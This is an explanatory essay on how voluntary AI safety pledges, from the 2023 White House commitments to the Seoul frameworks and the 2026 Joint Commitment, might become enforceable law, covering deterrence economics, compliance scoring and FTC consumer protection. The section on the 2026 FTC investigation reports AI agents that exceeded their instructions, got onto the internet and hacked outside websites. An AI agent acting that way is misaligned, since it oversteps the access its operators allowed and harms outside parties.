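# How voluntary AI safety commitments become enforceable regulation, and what stands in the way

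## What separates a promise from an enforceable rule

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government about how it will build, test or release AI, and no law requires anyone to keep it. A binding rule is a duty in a law or treaty, and breaking it has legal consequences. Companies and governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but few have become binding rules. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field, found that many companies had published voluntary safety frameworks, while only a limited number of jurisdictions had begun to formally require risk management, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

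Most of the promises concern general-purpose AI models. A model is the part of an AI product that produces its output. It is a huge collection of numerical settings that a company adjusts, using large quantities of text, images and other data, until the program gives useful answers. Older systems usually did one job, such as filtering spam. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) defines general-purpose systems as ones that can do many different tasks, "like writing, coding, translating languages or generating images". Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Since one model can end up inside a chatbot, a programming tool and a bank's fraud department, nobody can list all its uses when it goes on sale. This makes it hard to cover with laws that regulate products use by use.

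### Why governments began with promises

Governments sought voluntary commitments first mainly because they were faster than legislation. In May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission vice president responsible for technology, told reporters that the EU's AI Act would at best take effect in two and a half to three years. "That is obviously way too late," she said. She wanted a voluntary code within months, according to Blenkinsop's *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*, a Reuters report. Two months later President Joe Biden announced commitments that seven American companies would implement immediately. In the same speech, reproduced in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he added that managing the risk would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight". Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to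 Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that his officials wanted stricter rules and dedicated funding for regulators, which a law could supply but a promise could not.

In 2023 both governments described promises as a stopgap. That description no longer fits the United States well. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed new voluntary standards, which Trump called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. Companies are still making promises elsewhere too. By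 early December several of the same companies had signed ten more, the Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Five elements of an enforceable rule

A rule that a state can enforce needs five elements. An ordinary speed limit has them all.

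| Element | Meaning | Example: a speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definite duty | What someone must do or avoid, in words that both sides read the same way | Drive no faster than 50 km/h on this road |
| A legal basis | A statute or treaty that gives the duty legal force | The road traffic act |
| A test of compliance | A way to settle, yes or no, whether someone has met the duty | The reading on a radar gun |
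| A body with power to inspect | An agency that may check without an invitation | Police officers, who may stop a car |
| A sanction that outweighs the gain from breach | A cost larger than what the breach earns | A fine, and in the end the loss of the licence |

Vague duties are hard to enforce, whatever the sanction, because it is hard to show that anyone has breached them. The economist George Stigler observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that contracts seldom contain promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis", because nobody can enforce such promises unless the violation is flagrant. Some AI promises are similarly vague. The Joint Commitment of 2026 calls for "robust internal controls", but the word "robust" sets no threshold that a company could fail to meet.

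The 2023 White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough. To score companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own.

Inspection costs money, so the funding that Biden's officials asked for mattered. Stigler insisted that an agency, not "society", enforces a law, and that the agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. His example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases. The work cost $1,272,000, or about $100 a plant, plus overhead. An inspector can read a fur label on the spot, but checking a frontier model takes specialists and access to the company's systems.

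All five elements came together in an AI case that the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recounts. A political consultant used AI to clone Biden's voice and sent automated calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. A 1991 statute already banned automated calls with prerecorded voices unless the recipient had consented. The duty was definite, and consent supplied the test. The Federal Communications Commission had the authority to act, and it fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. Nobody had to pass a law about AI first. (Existing law reaches only harms that someone has already prohibited, though, and it usually arrives after the harm.)

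The Joint Commitment looks weak compared with a thirty-five-year-old telephone law. It has no statute behind it, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It provides for outside auditors, but a voluntary agreement cannot give them legal power to enter a company that no longer consents.

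### When a rule deters

The fifth element has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that an authority detects and punishes a breach, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the offender gains. The rule deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Building on Gary Becker's 1968 work, Stigler used the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it as a first approximation to the punishment an offender expects, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100.

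Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn $50 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early. The fine is $200 million, and the regulator catches one such breach in ten. The expected penalty is therefore $20 million, so breaking the rule is profitable on average even though the fine is four times the gain. The legislature could fund enough inspectors to catch three breaches in ten, which would raise the expected penalty to $60 million. Or it could leave detection alone and raise the fine above $500 million, which is the $50 million gain divided by the one-in-ten chance of being caught. A purely voluntary promise carries no fine, so the expected penalty is zero however closely anyone monitors the company.

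A regulator can raise fines without hiring more inspectors, but Stigler saw a limit to this approach. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a late safety report and a falsified one drew the same ruinous fine, a company that was already late would risk nothing more by falsifying. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the breach, which leaves less room to make up for weak detection with enormous fines.

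A fine can be based on the offender's gain or on the harm to others. The condition above cancels the gain. The standard economic formula, which FindLaw sets out, divides the harm by the probability of detection, so $1,000 of harm and a 25% chance of detection give a fine of $4,000. Under this formula, a company that cares only about average outcomes will break the rule only if it gains more than others lose. If the skipped test in the example exposed outsiders to $300 million of harm, the harm-based fine would be $3 billion, six times the fine needed to cancel the profit.

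The simple condition includes only the fine. Customers may also leave, investors may sell, and a regulator may order the company to withdraw the product. If lost business costs $150 million and a withdrawal costs $250 million, the total with the $200 million fine is $600 million. At the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected cost is $60 million, so the breach is no longer profitable.

VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* summarises good evidence from British finance on how much reputation can contribute to enforcement. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how share prices moved in the three days around each announcement of a regulatory penalty between 2001 and 2011. British regulators then published nothing until they had established misconduct and fixed the penalty, so all the news reached the market at once. Share-price losses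 averaged nine times the financial penalty, but the reputational loss appeared only where the firm had harmed its own customers or investors. The announcement had no effect on the share price where the victims were third parties.

That result matters for promises because reputation is most of what holds a company to one. Many of the harms that worry governments, such as a cyberattack carried out with a model's help, would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. If AI companies resemble British financial firms in this respect, concern for reputation will do least to prevent those harms. The British firms' losses also followed an official finding of guilt, which a broken promise normally doesn't produce. These conclusions are extrapolated from banks and brokers, and AI companies may have more to lose with employees or politicians. Still, the study gives little support for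 relying on reputation to prevent harm to third parties.

### Two rival expectations

Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives an optimistic account of how promises can become law. A company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies and governments then agree on shared commitments. As firms work out how to meet these commitments, the methods that work become industry best practice. Legislators can write that practice into law if too few firms follow it or if it proves insufficient. He cites aviation as a precedent, where safety practices that airlines adopted through their industry associations later formed the foundation for federal regulation.

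On this account, a promise can gain legal weight before a legislature acts. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. Once most of an industry runs a safety test, a developer that skips the test and causes harm has a harder case to defend.

Wildeford himself doubts that the sequence will be completed for AI. Companies can withdraw a promise whenever they like. A firm that keeps its promises while rivals break theirs may lose the market. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all firms would do better if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Aviation also had decades to learn from its accidents. He does not expect AI to allow as much time or as many mistakes, and concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding.

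The opposing view is that voluntary schemes reduce the pressure for law and end up replacing it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that because organising politically is costly for consumers, firms can head off a campaign for regulation by restraining themselves just enough that the campaign no longer seems worthwhile. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms did cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. Firms may therefore relax their restraint if the threat fades.

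Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the political half of this argument on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary effort by industry and asked again. The effort could be deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or only half of them took part. Modest efforts weakened support for strict regulation in all three groups. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on the work:

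| Voluntary effort by industry | Share of simulations in which supporters of regulation dominate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68% |
| All companies, shallow | 16% |
| All companies, deep | 4% |

Most of the drop comes from getting every firm to join, and little of it depends on how much the firms do. An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore look for a pledge that every firm could sign without having to do much.

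Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) looked at corporate practices such as switching to cage-free eggs and found that announcing a change could increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. The results conflict because some people take a promise as proof that companies are handling the problem, while others take it as an admission that there is one. None of these experiments concerned AI, so they show that both reactions occur but not which will dominate in the case of AI.

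A third possibility is that voluntary action delays law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a mathematical model of activists, firms and a regulator, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. The saving might justify the delay if the technology changes slowly.

The Joint Commitment gives some support to both camps. Internal controls and outside auditors also appear in state and federal draft legislation, as The News International noted, which is what one would expect if practice were becoming law. Yet Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the government's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better evidence will come from whether legislators copy the contents of such a document into a bill or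 cite its existence as a reason not to pass one.

### The case for staying voluntary

Some people think the voluntary stage is worth keeping for its own sake. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) welcomed the 2026 commitment as a path towards a self-regulation standard, though he thought it left other questions open.

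The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is probably that nobody yet knows which safety tests work best, and a statute can make a bad test hard to replace. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the 2023 promises, grant that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches and pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects, as a warning. The full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to help.

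Promises can also apply across borders more easily than statutes. A company that sells one model worldwide would rather follow one set of practices, and countries with different legal systems can endorse the same voluntary text. The G7 governments did so in October 2023 with a code of conduct for AI developers. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented that code as an international complement to the binding rules the EU was then finishing, so a government can want both a voluntary code and binding rules.

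However, outsiders can learn from a pilot only if the company reports what it did and how it turned out, and voluntary schemes often include no way to monitor this. Wang and colleagues warn that without monitoring, a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. They propose that each signatory voluntarily publish a report six months after making its commitments, covering what it has done about each one and whether it would have done the same without them.

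## The promises made to the White House in 2023

Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds, according to Wang and colleagues. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. All sixteen signed essentially the same text, although their businesses are very different and some barely develop models at all.

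### What the companies promised

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), groups eight commitments under safety, security and trust.

Two of the promises concern safety. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having their own staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

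Two of the promises concern security. In the first, the companies agreed to restrict access to unreleased model weights and to watch for insiders who might leak them. Weights are a model's numerical settings, and anyone who steals them has the model. In the second, the companies agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws.

The last four promises concern public trust. The companies would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with hidden watermarks. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests they had run. They would prioritise research on risks to society such as discrimination. They would also build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

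The scope clause excluded many models. The July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release its best model ever without those commitments applying to it. The September text covered such models by replacing the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company". It still excluded any smaller, cheaper model, however many people used it. Neither version explained how to measure "overall more powerful", so it was unclear whether a model that was better at programming but worse at languages was covered.

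The companies also said they meant the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document itself thus reflects the optimistic view that voluntary commitments lead to regulation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead towards binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

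The duration clause doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that a law in one state or in Europe had ended its promise everywhere.

### How well the companies did

Wang and colleagues tied each of their 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, to a verbatim excerpt from the text. With 16 companies, that gave 480 scores. They searched company blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and had to supply a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the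 whole group settled the rest by discussion.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
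| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (23% in the detailed results) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well the companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave full credit to firms that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight firms that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Many of these companies follow a shared industry standard for labelling content, and six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it.

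Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with a mean of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper's detailed results, however, give a mean of 22.9%. The difference matches a single company, Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros but the score table gives full marks. This affects only three of the 480 points, so the overall average hardly changes. Whichever score is right, most signatories had published nothing that showed they protected their weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators.

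The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is probably too harsh. The companies promised either to set up bounties or prizes, or to include AI systems in an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so five companies, including Google and Meta, got half marks for doing only one, even though one was enough to keep the promise. Giving them full credit would raise the average from 34% to 50%.

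Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. The September signatories had slightly less time to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business practices. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect what leading developers were already doing, and don't measure how much the promises changed their behavior.

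### Trying to check a vague promise

The commitment on societal risks shows the problem with a promise that has no test of compliance. Its heading is about research, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy", but the operative sentence is broader. In it, companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and proactively managing AI's risks.

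Wang and colleagues made the first four into indicators and left out the fifth. They then had to decide what each one meant.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Empowers trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Advances AI safety research | 12 |
| Advances privacy | 10 |
| Protects children | 11 |

To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy, which wasn't enough. The test is sensible, but the White House didn't write it and no company agreed to it.

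The child protection indicator is harder still, because it could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images, keeping young children off a chatbot, or both. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even when the company also did something counterproductive, so a stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point.

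Adobe had the opposite problem. It had published research on AI fairness, a subject very close to the commitment's heading, but it got no point for safety research because Wang and colleagues didn't count fairness research as safety research. Adobe could reasonably object, since nobody had defined what research would satisfy the commitment.

### Missing evidence and broken promises

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so it doesn't show that the company broke it. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private. Secrecy is also sometimes justified, because a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help people who want to steal them.

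This limits the finding on weights more than any other. The eleven companies that scored zero may have neglected security or just not disclosed their measures, and some had few valuable weights to guard. Still, every indicator on weight security had at least one company that publicly met it, so some disclosure was clearly possible.

Asking the companies directly gave similar results. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, public reporting and help for outsiders who find flaws.

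Companies' own claims of success also need checking. Meta counted publishing information about its models as information sharing, while Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done. The page doesn't prove compliance, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

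### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, and the next president can cancel it. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises "were not undone".

The promises had never depended on the government, since only the companies that made them could withdraw them. The White House had also created no mechanism to monitor them, so the new administration had nothing to dismantle. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and those reminders ended when it left office.

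Five of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment of September 2026 had also signed the 2023 commitments; the exception was xAI. The new document mostly concerns how a company supervises itself. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". If that group does its job, the new commitment will have more follow-up than the 2023 commitments had.

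The 2026 document is weaker on the path to law. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises, but the new text states only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

### How consumer law can make a promise bind

A company's public promise can already have legal consequences in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The law doesn't require companies to promise anything, but if a company tells customers something false about its product, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the statement as deception.

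The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception sets out what it has to show:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
- Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would take it the misleading way.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

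If a company's sales page states that outside experts test every new model before release, and the company then releases one that no outsider has tested, the FTC would have a strong case. The statement is definite and false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and a bank choosing between two chatbots might well pick the one with outside testing. If the page stated only that the company "cares deeply about safety", the FTC would struggle to show that the claim was false, because of the same vagueness that defeated Wang and colleagues' attempts at scoring.

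A company may sincerely promise to test its models and change its mind a year later, in which case the promise wasn't false when the company made it. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping the practice. A company that openly withdraws the promise before dropping the practice is much safer, which matters because AI companies have since revised their safety policies.

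Materiality is probably the biggest obstacle for the 2023 commitments. A customer might care whether a model has had safety tests, but few people choose a chatbot by how well its maker protects the weights, since the victims of a theft would mostly be other people. Deception law protects consumers who relied on what a company told them, so it misses harm to third parties, as reputation did in the British finance study.

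The sanction is also slow. A first deception case usually ends in an order to stop, and large fines come only if the company violates the order. Facebook is the best-known example. In 2012 it settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement put Facebook under a binding order. Seven years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

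This route therefore provides a legal basis and an agency with investigative powers, but the definite duty has to come from the company's own wording. That gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, or none, because precise promises give the FTC something to enforce.

(The ban on *unfair* practices doesn't depend on a promise. It covers conduct that causes substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC could use it against a company that had never published a word about safety.)

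### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, one day after the companies signed the Joint Commitment, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. AI companies had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since those reports.

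The investigation had begun in the summer, before the Joint Commitment existed. In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies about possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios, 2026).

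The request for marketing materials bears most directly on promises. Investigators can use those materials and the incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. But a demand of this kind is only a way to gather evidence before possible litigation, not an accusation of lawbreaking. The 2023 commitments also don't appear in the reported requests.

Those commitments would be an awkward basis for a case about the hacking incidents anyway. Several incidents involved unreleased models, but the companies had promised a red-teaming regime for "major public releases". The promise to protect unreleased weights covered people stealing a model, not what the model might do during testing. The companies did promise to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities, but that wording is hard to enforce.

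On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency didn't name them.

Neither company immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment on 30 September. In the documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also told investors that its position on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list many risks in such filings because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Even so, having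 to redesign its models would be a heavier consequence than any the 2023 commitments provided for.

Anthropic's complaint about unequal treatment is hard to judge from outside. Curi thought the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to bear out the company's warning. But OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena, and the FTC planned to send demands to more organisations. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI, so the agency is close to the president. The law is so general that the FTC has wide discretion over whose statements to examine, and a company may reasonably worry about how the agency will use it.

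States can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their case fits deception law better than the hacking incidents do, because the alleged victims used the product and heard the claims about it.

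## What the international AI summits produced

After companies had made their promises to the White House, governments began trying to agree on AI safety with one another at a series of summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each summit ended with a declaration. These declarations are not treaties, so governments and companies can ignore them without breaking the law.

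| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | What they agreed | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and countries should study the risks together | A scientific report and another summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries; 16 companies, later 20 | Governments would develop shared risk thresholds, and companies would publish safety frameworks | Work on both before the Paris summit |
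| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or the UK | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Work on AI's energy use, and meetings that other bodies were already planning |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at the first count, including the US, the UK and China | More people should have access to AI, and to the skills to use it | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and examples |

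At Bletchley, the governments agreed on what the problem was and left each country to choose its own policies. A smaller group, without China, also reached an understanding with leading developers about testing models before release. Four major developers had agreed to open their systems to Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to provide the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

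The leaders at Seoul affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) and added an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 nations went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities, such as helping to build biological or chemical weapons, would pose "severe risks" without safeguards (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). China attended but didn't sign. The agreement on thresholds was the closest any of the four summits came to a common limit that governments could later write into law, and the Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

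Bletchley had been called an "AI Safety Summit", but France called the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave much of its attention to investment and public benefit. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing the summit's statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The governments that did sign noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not report whether anyone had kept them.

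India called its meeting the "AI Impact Summit" and put development and access first. The US and the UK both endorsed its declaration, which had more signatories than those of the other three summits. The declaration was easy to sign because the initiatives it described were voluntary and no country had to change its laws.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The most specific text from any of the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul. The first 16 companies included firms from South Korea, China, France, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In one long sentence, they restated all eight subjects of the White House commitments, from red-teaming to addressing society's greatest challenges. This spread those promises well beyond the American companies that had made most of them. The new material is in eight numbered clauses,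 reproduced in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

| Clause | What each company promised | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Assessment before and during training is only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated | The company sets them, with input from "trusted actors" |
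| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
| IV | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | The company judges how much risk remains |
| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this | No amount of money or effort |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | What counts as sufficient |
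| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out the clauses above | It may hold back some risky or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in checking it, "if at all" | It may answer that they don't |

Suppose a company decides under clause II that a model would be intolerable if it could guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. Tests then show that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks them, and tests again. If it concludes that the remaining risk is below its threshold, clause IV lets it release the model. If not, it has promised to stop, even if a rival is about to release something similar.

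That is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House text. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it loses money if it decides they aren't. It can also revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. The companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't agree on a test of compliance or on anyone outside the company to apply it.

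Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anyone can check online whether a framework exists, so this is the only part of the commitments that outsiders can score without first creating their own criteria, as Wang and colleagues had to do for the White House promises.

### How many companies published a framework

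Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six of the other eight companies as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient count could include both, bringing the number of companies that honoured the commitment to 14. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues,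 2026) used the stricter count and found that eight of the 20 had failed to honour their commitment, including all three Chinese signatories.

By mid-2026, there was little sign that companies which had missed the deadline had since published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety and used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies were more than a year past the deadline, and the Seoul commitments set no penalty for missing it.

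Not all of the published frameworks make the promises in clauses II and IV. METR found that nine of the twelve contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by the end of 2025 fewer than a third of the signatories had put the core of the Seoul commitments into their own published policies. The Future of Life Institute reported that four of those six have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

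The Seoul summit probably deserves some credit for the frameworks that do exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it, and the other nine came afterwards, several just before the deadline. Wildeford, who was in Paris at the time, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. However, the EU's AI Act became law between the Seoul and Paris summits, which gave companies selling in Europe another reason to write a framework.

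### Why summit texts stall

A summit declaration needs every signatory's consent. Governments that compete over AI are reluctant to accept limits that a rival might evade, so drafters tend to remove whatever the most hesitant major country objects to. Even this doesn't guarantee agreement. The Paris statement committed its signatories to very little, yet two of the countries that mattered most for frontier AI refused to sign it.

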